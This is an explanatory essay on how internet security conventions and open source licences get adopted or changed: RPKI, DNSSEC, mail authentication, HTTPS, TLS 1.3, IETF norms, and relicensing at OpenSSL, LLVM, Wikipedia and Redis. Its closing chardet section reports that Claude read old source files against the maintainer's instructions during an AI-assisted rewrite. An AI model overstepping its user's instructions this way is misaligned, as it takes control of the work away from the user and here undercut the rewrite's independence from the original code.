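The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) deals with this kind of false claim. Five regional registries hand out internet addresses, and since 2011 they have also issued certificates to the holders. A holder uses its certificate to sign a record that names an address block, the network that may announce it, and the smallest piece the network may announce separately. Other networks download these records and compare them with the routes they receive. A route is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it conflicts with one, and "not found" if no record covers it. Networks that check drop invalid routes but keep "not found" ones, because otherwise they would lose contact with every holder that hasn't signed a record.

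If YouTube had signed a record authorizing announcements of only its full block of 1,024 addresses, networks that checked such records would have dropped Pakistan Telecom's announcement. They would also have dropped YouTube's emergency announcements of smaller blocks until YouTube signed new records for them.

RPKI covers only the first network on a path. An attacker can announce a path that falsely claims a direct link to YouTube's network, and the route will still count as valid. This attack is weaker, because the attacker can't use a smaller block and has to compete with the real route, often over a longer path. RPKI also doesn't stop a network from passing genuine routes to neighbours that shouldn't get them. In 2017 the IETF published BGPsec, which signs every step of a path. Almost nobody uses it, because it protects a path only if every network on that path has adopted it.

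### Why the first to adopt gain little

Suppose a bank, a hospital, a school and a hijacker are each connected only to the same carrier. The hijacker announces a small piece of the bank's address block.

| Who acts | Where the hospital's and school's traffic for the bank goes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | To the hijacker |
| The bank signs a record | To the hijacker, because nobody checks |
| The hospital checks routes | To the hijacker, because there is no record |
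| The bank signs and the hospital checks | To the hijacker |
| The bank signs and the carrier checks | To the bank |

In the fourth row, the hospital drops the false route and sends its traffic along the genuine one, but that route runs through the carrier, which still accepts the false route and forwards the traffic to the hijacker. In the last row, the carrier drops the false route, which protects everyone, including the school, which has done nothing.

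But the carrier has little reason to act first. Suppose that hijacks cost each customer 4 a year, that signing costs 1, and that a customer with a signed record would pay 2 for a carrier that checks. Checking costs the carrier 5. If three customers sign and the carrier checks, each customer gains 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and the carrier gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. But a customer who signs alone loses 1, and a carrier that checks before anyone has signed loses 5. RPKI is a case of layering, which removes the penalty for a mismatch but doesn't benefit the first adopter.

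At the beginning of 2019, eight years after the registries began issuing certificates, signed records covered only about one in eight routes under IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system. Large carriers then began checking routes against these records. AT&T started dropping invalid routes from other networks in February 2019, and most of the other big international carriers followed over the next few years. In May 2024, signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes for the first time, according to the monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. The share was a little higher in 2025.

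Many smaller networks still don't check whether routes are valid, but the table shows why this matters less than their number suggests. The network analysts Doug Madory and Job Snijders estimated in 2024 that an invalid route spread only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would.

The carriers' timing is harder to explain. In April 2018, thieves hijacked routes to Amazon's naming servers and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. In June 2019, a leak through Verizon disrupted much of the web. In 2020, the internet company Cloudflare launched a website that named the providers that did not check routes. The registries had also made it possible to sign routes by filling in a web form. These events overlap too much to separate their effects, but signing grew fastest once the carriers had given it a use, which fits the example.

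### Names and DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into an address. A user's computer sends a query to a resolver, usually run by the internet provider. The resolver queries the servers responsible for the name and stores the answer for reuse. In the original design, the resolver accepted the first reply that matched its question and carried the right transaction number. There were only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker could send a flood of forged replies and hope that one matched.

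Resolvers seemed fairly safe because each stored answer blocked further attempts at forgery for hours. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way round this. The attacker asks for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.org and 2.example.org, and each forged reply includes a false address for the servers of the whole domain. Every new name gives the attacker another chance to guess. Software makers agreed in secret on a patch that also randomised the port a resolver asks from, which raised the number of possible combinations to about four billion. The patch worked well enough to make a full repair much less urgent.

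That repair was DNSSEC, which the IETF had first specified in 1997. The owner of a domain signs its records, the operator of the domain above it vouches for the owner's key, and this chain continues up to the root of the naming system. A resolver that checks the signatures can detect any forgery. The design took years to settle. Bellovin (1998) described a difficulty with negative answers. Owners signed their records offline to keep the private key safe, but nobody can sign in advance a separate denial for every name that someone might ask about. The designers solved this by having owners sign statements about the gaps between names. These statements let outsiders list every name in a domain, so in 2008 the designers added a version that disguised the names. The root was signed in 2010 and .com in 2011.

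APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, measured that about a third of internet users had resolvers that checked signatures by 2025, up from around one in seven in the mid-2010s. Domain owners have been much slower to sign, and only about one in twenty .com domains has a signature.

Routing and naming have the same first-adopter problem, so something else must explain why routing security was adopted more widely. One difference is the number of people who have to act. A few dozen carriers can protect most routes, but hundreds of millions of domains need signatures, and their owners mostly leave signing to the company that sold them the name. The resolvers that check signatures are more concentrated, and checking spread as large operators such as Google and Comcast turned it on for all their users.

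Mistakes also tend to do more harm in DNSSEC than in routing security. If a network's routing records expire, its routes become "not found" and traffic continues, although a wrong record can still cut it off. If a domain's DNSSEC signatures expire, resolvers that check them treat the domain as forged, and their users can't reach it. The messaging company Slack ran into trouble while adopting DNSSEC in September 2021 and withdrew it abruptly, which made Slack unreachable to some customers for about a day. Website owners also had less to gain from DNSSEC, because browsers already use web encryption to warn visitors who land on an impostor's server.

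National domains offer a rough test of these explanations. The registries for the Netherlands and Sweden gave discounts to companies that signed their customers' domain names with DNSSEC, and about half or more of the names under .nl and .se are now signed. The technology and the risks were the same as in .com. DNSSEC therefore seems to have stalled elsewhere mainly because nobody paid the companies that could have turned it on in bulk.

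### Mail

The mail protocol, SMTP, lets the sending machine state any return address, much as anyone can write any name on the back of an envelope. For a long time, social pressure was enough to limit abuse. DSHR's Blog reproduces the official rebuke that followed the first mass advertisement in May 1978 and says the rebuke pretty much fixed the problem for 16 years. By the time commercial spam arrived in 1994, a reprimand from the network's managers meant nothing to most senders.

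By the following April, an engineer had drafted a login extension for SMTP, which let a mail provider make its own customers log in before it sent their messages. The extension gave the receiving provider no way to check whether a stranger's message was genuine, which is the problem behind forged mail. It therefore does not prove the blog's claim that the original design was easy to repair.

Later additions let a domain's owner list the machines that may send its mail (SPF, 2006), sign messages (DKIM, 2007), and tell recipients what to do with messages that fail both the SPF and DKIM checks (DMARC, 2012). The first adopters again gained little. A bank could sign all its mail, but recipients still had to accept unsigned messages because most legitimate mail was unsigned. Senders had little reason to hurry until the largest mailbox providers began to require these measures of bulk senders in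 2024.

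## How web traffic came to be encrypted

Like mail, the web started without encryption. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, sent them in readable form, so anyone who ran a network between a visitor and a site could read or change them. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading browser, introduced HTTPS, which sends pages through an encrypted channel. According to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, its main purpose then was to protect payments and passwords. For two decades, the norm was to leave most other pages unencrypted.

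HTTPS also lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. The site presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browser makers trust) vouches that a public key belongs to the site's domain. Without that check, an attacker could pose as the site over an encrypted connection.

### The rise in HTTPS since 2015

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Google, which makes Chrome, both measure the share of page loads that use HTTPS.

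| Year | Firefox, worldwide | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 30–45%, depending on the platform |
| 2016 | 39% in January, 50% in October | over 50% on desktops, over 40% on Android |
| 2017 | 58% in June, 67% in December | 64% on Android, over 75% on Macs |
| 2018 | 77% in December | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
| 2019 | – | 72–95% |
| 2020 | 81% in February | about 95–99% |
| 2022 | 82% in November | – |
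| 2025 | about 80% in December | 84% on Linux, 95% on Windows |

The first and last Firefox figures come from Willison (2025), the October 2016 figure from Threatpost, those for June 2017 and 2020 from Changelog's *Let's Encrypt*, the 2022 figure from Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate*, and the other two from Let's Encrypt's year-end reviews. The Chrome figures for 2015, 2020 and 2025 come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), those for 2016 from Google (2016) and VentureBeat, those for 2017 from Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*, those for 2018 from Google's July 2018 announcement, and the range for 2019 from Aas and colleagues.

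Data from both Chrome and Firefox show HTTPS use climbing steeply until about 2020 and then levelling off. The level differs between the two browsers, perhaps because their data come from different samples of people. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that only 0.7% of people using Firefox's standard version had opted in to sharing usage data, whereas Chrome collected it unless people opted out.

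Much of Chrome's remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No authority can confirm who owns such an address, because many homes use the same one. Excluding traffic to private addresses, the HTTPS share in 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Macs.

TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of requests from people, excluding bots, used HTTPS in 2026, up from 98.0% a year earlier. This isn't comparable with the figures in the table because it excludes bots and counts requests, and one page can generate hundreds of them.

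### The surveillance disclosures and the IETF's declaration

Some large sites switched before the public knew much about mass surveillance. Gmail made HTTPS its default in 2010, and Twitter did in 2012. In June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. They showed that the agency was tapping communication lines on an enormous scale. Farrell, Badii and colleagues write in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that many engineers had believed widespread surveillance was too expensive to be practical. The disclosures showed that they were wrong.

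The IETF held informal meetings on pervasive monitoring in July 2013, opened a mailing list in August and devoted a plenary session to it in November. In May 2014 it published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which recorded a consensus that designers should make such monitoring harder where possible. The document uses "attack" for anything that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, whatever the motive. A protocol can't block criminals and still admit well-meaning monitors, because both use the same techniques.

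The declaration required only that anyone writing a standard be able to explain, if asked, how they had considered monitoring. Even so, the final round of comments ran to more than 1,000 emails, and some participants who agreed with the message objected to writing it into the IETF's rules. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF doesn't control what people deploy.

Its influence came mostly through later protocols. HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP that the IETF published in 2015, can run without encryption because the designers couldn't agree to require it. But the main browsers supported HTTP/2 only over HTTPS, so a site that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt.

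Much of the early growth came from large sites. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of traffic at an internet provider, links a rise in 2014 to YouTube's move to HTTPS. In 2016 Google and Facebook accounted for about 65% of the HTTPS traffic it measured. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen and Moura, 2016) attributes an "encryption rush" to the disclosures, and the timing fits. But sites had other reasons to switch. From August 2014 Google's search engine slightly favoured HTTPS pages, and some internet providers were inserting adverts or tracking codes into their customers' traffic. The disclosures probably sped up a change that had already begun. There is less reason to think the IETF's declaration was necessary, since any site could already use HTTPS.

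### Free certificates

For a small site, the main obstacle to encryption was getting a certificate. Aas and colleagues put the average 2015 price of a basic one-year certificate from the five largest authorities at $178. The administrator also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, install the certificate and repeat the process every year or so. Installation alone often took over an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse.

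Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and made the process free and automatic:

1. A program on the site's server asks for a certificate for, say, example.org.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value for the program to publish at a set address on example.org.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the value, which shows that the program controls the site.
4. It issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

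Automation kept certificates cheap enough to issue for free. Charging nothing also made automation easier, because a hosting company could encrypt millions of customers' sites without billing anyone. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies had integrated the service.

The founders of Let's Encrypt started work in 2012 as two separate groups. They joined forces in May 2013, a month before Snowden's first disclosures, so the project did not begin as a response to them.

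HTTPS grew faster after Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates, but those certificates appear to account directly for only a small part of the rise. Helme, a security researcher, points out that HTTPS's share of Firefox page loads grew by about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt opened and about one point a month afterwards. In September 2019, however, Let's Encrypt's certificates protected only 3.7% of the new HTTPS connections made by users of Firefox's test version. If page loads followed the same pattern, that would be about 3% of all page loads (3.7% of roughly 80%), whereas HTTPS's share had risen by about 40 points. New connections are an imperfect guide to page loads, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

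Most of the rise in encrypted page loads therefore came from sites that did not use Let's Encrypt certificates, and many of these sites could easily have paid for one. Among 100 leading sites that Google tracked, the number using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71 in the year to October 2017. Let's Encrypt may have indirectly caused some of the rise, since other companies also began offering free certificates, though Cloudflare had done so since 2014.

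Let's Encrypt matters much more if one counts sites instead of page loads. By January 2019 it had certified 58% of the domain names with working HTTPS. Many of these belonged to people who would never have paid $178 for a certificate or spent an afternoon installing one. Their sites probably would not have adopted HTTPS without cheap, automatic certificates, though another organisation might have issued them.

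### Browser warnings

In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords. In July 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". About 70% of Firefox's page loads already used HTTPS by then, so the 2018 label can't explain most of the rise. The HTTPS share of Firefox's page loads grew by about 20 percentage points in 2017 and only 10 in 2018. The earlier warnings may have contributed more. Google had also announced in 2016 that it would eventually label all unencrypted pages, which gave site owners a reason to switch early.

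The label didn't prevent the plateau. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Many sites also redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS too quickly for the label to appear. An attacker can intercept the initial HTTP connection and send the visitor elsewhere.

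In October 2025 Google said that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Earlier in 2026 Google turned the feature on for people who had chosen extra protection, and on 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that it was on by default for everyone. Private addresses are exempt, and Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and that Google says no other browser has made this the default for all users.

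Since March 2025, Firefox has tried HTTPS first and, if that fails, fallen back to HTTP without warning the user. Attack & Defense (2025), a blog about Firefox's security, estimates that this increased HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%.

### Why a few browsers could move millions of sites

Browsers are a control point because nearly every website visit passes through one of a handful of them. It mattered just as much that a site could switch to HTTPS without waiting for other sites. Browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s, so a site that adopted it could still serve almost all its visitors.

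Let *g* be what a site's owner gains from encryption, *w* what warnings on an unencrypted site would cost her in lost visitors, and *c* the cost of switching. She switches when

*g* + *w* > *c*.

Suppose a site owner's gain from encryption, *g*, is 40 a year, browsers don't warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and buying and installing a certificate costs 240. She won't switch to encryption unless automation cuts the cost to, say, 10. An owner who gains nothing from encryption won't pay even 10, but she will if she would otherwise lose 30 because of browser warnings.

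This condition doesn't depend on the share of other sites that have switched, whereas that share determined whether anyone would leave a convention. Routing security and DNSSEC lack this advantage, because signatures do nothing until others check them. Aas and colleagues make the same point about DANE, a 2012 scheme that would have let site owners vouch for their own keys through DNSSEC. Browsers and sites each had no reason to adopt it until the other did.

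In practice, some sites depended on others when switching to encryption. Browsers block many unencrypted components on an encrypted page, so a newspaper that switched before its advertising suppliers did could lose revenue.

What browser makers could do depended on how many sites had already switched. If Chrome had asked permission before every unencrypted page in 2015, it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. People would have learned to click through the warnings or moved to another browser. As HTTPS spread, browsers could penalize unencrypted sites more harshly without disrupting as much browsing, so the order of events mattered. Large sites switched first, cheap certificates let small ones follow, and only then could browsers press the rest. Warnings weren't necessary for the first half of the rise, but the long plateau suggests that the last few percent won't switch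 without them.

Google still uses this control point. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, P-256. Google cites the growing urgency of moving to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that depend on those keys have just over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

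### The 2024 rules for bulk mail

Google and Yahoo did something similar for mail in February 2024. Google requires anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. The visible sender domain must also match one that passes the checks. These senders must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail in one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Gmail can delay or reject mail from senders who don't comply. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

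SPF and DKIM were by then more than fifteen years old. As with browsers, the mailbox providers could impose a severe penalty only once most legitimate senders would pass the test. Their rule also has weaknesses, since a sender can use its DMARC policy to ask recipients to do nothing about forgeries, and a fraudster can register a lookalike domain and authenticate it correctly.

### How old equipment resists a new version

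Even when everyone who designs and runs a protocol agrees to change it, equipment already on the network may hinder the change. HTTPS relies on TLS to set up its encryption. The IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, partly to fix weaknesses in earlier versions and hide more from eavesdroppers. TLS already had a way to introduce new versions. A browser sends the number of the newest version it supports, and a server that doesn't recognise that version should reply with the newest one it supports.

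No new version of TLS had appeared since TLS 1.2 in 2008, and many servers had never received a higher version number. When they did, some dropped the connection instead of replying with an older version. TLS 1.3 therefore leaves the old version field at the value for TLS 1.2 and puts the true version in a separate field that older servers ignore.

Many firewalls and filters between browser and server also blocked connections whose opening messages didn't look like existing versions of TLS. In 2017 Google had to turn off a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome after it failed with filtering equipment that schools and companies used. The designers solved this by making the start of a TLS 1.3 connection look like the resumption of a TLS 1.2 session. The browser sends a meaningless session number, the server repeats it, and both can send a message that TLS 1.2 required but that has no function in TLS 1.3.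 The IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018 with this disguise included.

An amendment procedure can thus stop working if nobody uses it. David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, designed a remedy called GREASE, which Chrome adopted in 2016 and the IETF published in 2020. The IETF reserved a set of values that it will never give a meaning. Chrome includes a random selection of them in the lists of options it offers servers. A correct server ignores them, but one that rejects unfamiliar options fails while its maker is still testing it. Without GREASE, the fault might appear only when a real new option was introduced years later, after thousands of companies had installed the server.

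GREASE protects only the parts of a protocol that have such reserved values, and a careless programmer could defeat it by ignoring those values and still rejecting other unknown ones. Encryption protects more, because it prevents equipment from reading the information and so from depending on it. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic, encrypts most of its control information partly for this reason. As a result, network managers can see less when something goes wrong.

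### Norms the IETF set for itself

These problems also led engineers to reconsider one of the internet's oldest norms. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited the early standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. His advice, known as the robustness principle, helped imperfect programs work together. But if every receiver tolerates a faulty message, the sender's programmer never learns of the fault. Later programs then have to tolerate the fault too, and it becomes part of the protocol in practice.

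In RFC 9413 (2023), written for the Internet Architecture Board, Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argued that programs should often reject faulty messages so that someone fixes the cause. Postel's advice made more sense when software was hard to update. RFC 9413 is not binding, but practice had already begun to change. TLS 1.3 and QUIC require programs to end a connection after many kinds of error. Programs must still ignore correctly formed options they don't recognize, and GREASE tests whether they do.

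The IETF was slower to revise its rule that every specification must discuss security, which it put into its instructions to authors in 1993 (RFC 1543). These discussions were often token, and the IETF did not set out what they should contain until RFC 3552 in 2003. Authors then had to state which attacks they had considered, which they had left out and why, and what risks remained. They had to assume an attacker who could read, alter, delete or insert almost any message on the network. This norm has its own control point, because the IETF's steering group can hold back a specification that falls short.

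Other norms have lasted without being locked in, because participants still want them. In 1996 the IETF's leaders published RFC 1984, which opposed government limits on the strength of encryption and schemes to give governments copies of keys. In 2015 the IETF made RFC 1984 a best current practice without changing a word. Farrell and colleagues explain that the arguments for it had not changed.

RFC 2804 (2000) recorded the IETF's decision not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. It argued that national laws differ and that access for wiretappers would make protocols more complex and less secure. It took no moral position on wiretapping itself. The norm was tested during the work on TLS 1.3, when banks and other companies asked for a way to decrypt traffic inside their own networks. The IETF didn't adopt their proposals. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards body,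 published a variant of TLS 1.3 that allowed such decryption.

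## Why open source licences are hard to change

A website owner can switch to HTTPS without asking anyone, but a programmer who wrote a program with 600 other people needs their permission to change its licence, because each of them owns the part they wrote. Unlike the obstacles that hold a convention in place, this one can remain even when nearly everyone wants the change and nobody would lose by moving first. Anyone who refuses can still keep the new terms off her own code.

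### What a licence permits and requires

An open source licence lets anyone copy, modify and distribute a program under certain conditions. A permissive licence, such as the MIT or BSD licence, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice with the code, so a company can use the code in a closed-source product. A copyleft licence also requires people to pass on the same terms. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a modified version has to supply the source code and license the whole work under the GPL. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) applies this rule to changes in a software library but lets other programs use the library under their own terms.

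These conditions bind users even if they haven't signed anything. In 2008 a US appeals court confirmed, in a case about model-railway software, that a copyright owner can sue for infringement over a breach even if he gave the program away. Copyleft is therefore backed by the threat of a lawsuit, which most technical standards lack.

A program's copyright owner can release new versions on different terms, but people who already have an earlier version keep the terms they received. Under version 3 of the GPL, permission is irrevocable as long as the recipient meets the conditions. A licence change therefore applies only to future code, and anyone who dislikes it can start a fork, a separate project that continues from the last version released under the old terms.

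Tightening a permissive licence is much easier than relaxing a copyleft one. The MIT licence allows almost anything, so a project can usually put its next version under stricter terms without consulting its contributors. Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, announced a move from MIT to the GPL in November 2026. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project's complaint that others had copied unfinished code without credit or used language models to disguise where it came from. Developers of OpenBSD and similar systems, who rely on some of Asahi's code and avoid the GPL, criticised the move. The GPL does not permit a switch to MIT, so a project that wants to make one has to ask the code's copyright holders.

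### One veto per contributor

Ramsey (2025) explains in *PHP License Update* that people who contribute code to a project normally keep their copyright and only implicitly allow others to use the code under the project's existing licence. The project may therefore need their permission to change the licence. It can avoid this by asking every contributor to sign an agreement that gives it wider rights, but it has to arrange this early.

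OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, took about three years to change its licence. The old licence dated from the 1990s and required an acknowledgement in any advertisement that mentioned the software (Meeker, 2018, *OpenSSL Moves to Apache 2.0 Software License*). In autumn 2015 the project began requiring contributor agreements to prepare for a move to the widely used Apache License. In March 2017 it set out to contact everyone who had ever contributed. OpenSSL's *Licensing Update* (2017) reported nearly 400 people and more than 31,000 changes. A year later, OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018) reported that over 600 people had replied and more than 98% of them had agreed. The project removed the code of those who refused and appealed for help in finding the last couple of dozen contributors. It finished by December 2018.

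In a mailing-list thread called *License change agreement*, a participant complained that OpenSSL's email about changing its licence treated silence as consent, which he said no jurisdiction he knew of would accept.

A large project can't count on unanimity even when a licence change is popular. If each of 600 contributors has a 98% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 180,000, and on average twelve will refuse. Even if each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity is only 55%. OpenSSL could change its licence because it could delete or rewrite the code of contributors who refused. That is a small job if they wrote little, but it may be hopeless if one of them wrote the core of the program.

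LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, took longer. It adopted a new licence on 19 January 2019, according to the LLVM Foundation's *Community Health & Infrastructure*. New code came under that licence immediately, but about 300,000 earlier changes still had to be relicensed. *2021 LLVM Relicensing November2021 Update* (LLVM Project, 2021) describes a search for copyright holders that began with some 2,800 email addresses and 220 companies, since employers often own what their staff write. By November 2021, agreements covered over 94% of the lines contributed between 2001 and 2019 (LLVM Project, 2021). Most of the missing agreements were from people who had each contributed relatively little. In 2022 the project began to look for contributions that were too trivial for copyright to protect and so needed no licence (LLVM Project, 2022).

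Meanwhile, LLVM required contributors to offer new code under both the old licence and the new one. This let work continue during the search, but the project had to turn away code from others who used only the new licence, according to *Relicensing next step*, a proposal to end the requirement around the release of LLVM 19 in 2024.

### Linux and Wikipedia

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit that publishes the GPL, encourages authors to license their work under a particular version "or any later version". Linus Torvalds put the Linux kernel under version 2 in 1992 without that wording, and in 2000 he added a note that only version 2 applied unless a file was marked otherwise. The kernel is still under version 2, although the FSF published version 3 in June 2007. By then, thousands of people had contributed to the kernel, and some had died or disappeared.

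Wikipedia had a similar problem, but with far more authors. It began in 2001 under the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the FSF had written for software manuals. Anyone who reprinted a short article had to print the whole licence with it. Many newer projects used Creative Commons licences instead, and WIPO's *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009) notes that the two licence types were not interchangeable, so editors couldn't freely combine text from both.

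Wikipedia's terms, however, allowed reuse under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or any later version". The Signpost's *GFDL 1.3* (2008) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used this:

1. The foundation negotiated with the FSF, which published version 1.3 on 3 November 2008.
2. Version 1.3 let the operators of wikis move their content to a Creative Commons copyleft licence.
3. The permission expired on 1 August 2009 and excluded material that people copied in from elsewhere after version 1.3 appeared. Without that exclusion, someone could have pasted another author's GFDL manual into a wiki to change its licence.
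4. Wikimedia put the change to a vote of its contributors. According to Phoebe (2009), in *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed*, 75.8% of the 17,462 voters were in favour, 10.5% were against and the rest had no opinion.

Wikipedia switched in June 2009, seven months after the new version of its licence appeared. The 1,829 people who voted against the switch could not withhold their text, because they had agreed in advance to later versions.

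Those few words explain only part of the difference between Linux and Wikipedia, because the two communities also wanted different things. In September 2006 Torvalds polled about thirty leading kernel developers on a draft of version 3, and nearly all preferred version 2. Many objected to a rule that makers of consumer devices must let owners install modified software. Linux is therefore mainly a case of a norm persisting because the people bound by it wanted to keep it. OpenSSL is a better comparison for Wikipedia, since both communities strongly favoured a change. OpenSSL had no amendment procedure and needed three years to trace a few hundred people. Wikipedia could never have traced all its authors, because many had edited anonymously.

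The clause also has a drawback, because contributors who accept it give the FSF power over the terms of their work. If the kernel had included it, users could still have used the kernel under version 2, but anyone could also have released an improved kernel under version 3 alone. Torvalds could not have added those improvements to his own kernel without moving it to version 3.

An amendment procedure can also become harder to use over time. In 2000 the programming language PHP adopted a licence that let the PHP Group, a body of early developers, issue new versions. By the time PHP wanted to replace this unusual licence, there was no public record of how the group made decisions, so Ramsey's proposal assumed that all ten members had to agree. LWN's *The retirement of the PHP license* (2026) quotes his account of tracking them down. He also needed consent from Perforce, a company that had inherited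 rights in part of the code, and allowed six months for discussion before a vote, which was unanimous. *Voluntary retirement of the PHP License* (Ramsey, 2026) announced the end of the old licence on 4 May, two years after members of the group began approving the idea. Ramsey did not have to ask PHP's other contributors, partly because the licence let the PHP Group issue new versions and partly because the change removed only conditions that benefited the group and Perforce.

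### When a company controls the code

A company with sufficient rights in a program can change its licence quickly. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, could do this because outside contributors had signed an agreement that let it relicense their work. In August 2023 it replaced Terraform's open source licence with one that forbids using the software to compete with HashiCorp, though each version becomes open source after four years. Companies that sold services based on Terraform forked the last open version, and in September the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, adopted the fork as OpenTofu. Terraform was still under the restrictive licence when IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025.

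The company behind Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, did not need such an agreement, because Redis was under the permissive BSD licence. In March 2024 it moved new versions to restrictive terms, including the Server Side Public License (SSPL), under which anyone who sells the software as a service must publish the code of the whole service. Techzine's *Redis returns to open source after damaging community relationship* explains that the company wanted to stop large cloud companies from profiting without contributing much.

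Within days, developers had started a fork called Valkey, which kept the BSD licence and had the support of Amazon, Google and Oracle. By May 2025 it had over 700 contributors, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. Linux distributions, the collections through which many people install software, began to replace Redis with Valkey. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) argues that this mattered because Redis lost developers who discover software through a distribution's defaults.

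On 1 May 2025 Redis became available under an open source licence again, the Affero GPL (AGPL), a copyleft licence that also covers people who let others use a modified program over a network. Redis's founder, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had rejoined the company the previous November and pushed for the change. heise online's *Redis* reports the view of the chief executive, Rowan Trollope, that the SSPL had served its purpose, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own version. Elastic, a search software company, had similarly left open source in 2021 and added the AGPL in 2024, after Amazon created a fork.

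The AGPL places more requirements on users than Redis's original BSD licence did, so the company kept part of its revision rather than returning to its founding norm. Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez (2025), later said that the main difference between the AGPL and the SSPL was that people understood the AGPL. Familiar licences have increasing returns, because a company that has already studied one can more easily accept the next program released under it.

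The right to fork restrains an owner most when a few large users have a lot to lose. Suppose new terms would cost each of three cloud companies 10 million a year, and maintaining a fork would cost 12 million a year. None would pay for a fork alone, but if they shared the cost, each would pay 4 million to avoid losing 10 million. If the same total loss of 30 million fell on 30,000 small firms, each would lose only 1,000, and probably none would organise a fork. A successful fork preserves the old terms for users willing to switch to it, but the owner may still keep the new terms, as HashiCorp did.

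### Rewriting a program to escape its licence

Copyright protects a program's code as written but not its function (Weinberg, 2026), so anyone may write a new program that does the same job and license it as they like. Companies have traditionally done this in a "clean room", where one team studies the original and writes a description, and another team that has never seen the original writes the new program from that description. The method was slow and expensive, so few open source projects used it.

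Mark Pilgrim published chardet, a library that detects the character encoding of text, under the LGPL in 2006. The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it since 2012, said in 2021 that he saw no way to change it. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a replacement in five days, and in March 2026 he released it as a new version of chardet under the MIT licence.

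Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet. He argued that they knew the old code well, so their rewrite was not a clean-room one, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

The evidence mostly supports Blanchard, though his process had flaws. Blanchard says in *chardet rewrite controversy* that Claude's training data included chardet and that Claude read old files during the work, some on his instructions and some against them. One of these was a 567-line file that it read after writing the detection engine. A plagiarism checker found 0.04% average similarity between the new version and the previous one, whereas most earlier pairs of consecutive versions scored above 80%. Corbet points out that such tests can miss copying, because a program translated into another programming language would also look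 different but still derive from the original. But Blanchard's version also has a different structure. The old program ran many detectors in parallel, while the new one passes text through twelve stages in sequence.

Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said later that month that he saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to use the LGPL. His reason was that nobody had identified any protected material surviving from earlier versions (Willison, 2026). No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when Blanchard wrote his account.

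Blanchard later switched to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions, to avoid the question of whether anyone owns AI-written code. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, states as a principle that only a natural person can be an author. A developer who uses a permissive licence loses little if part of her code has no owner, but copyleft works only if somebody has a copyright to enforce.

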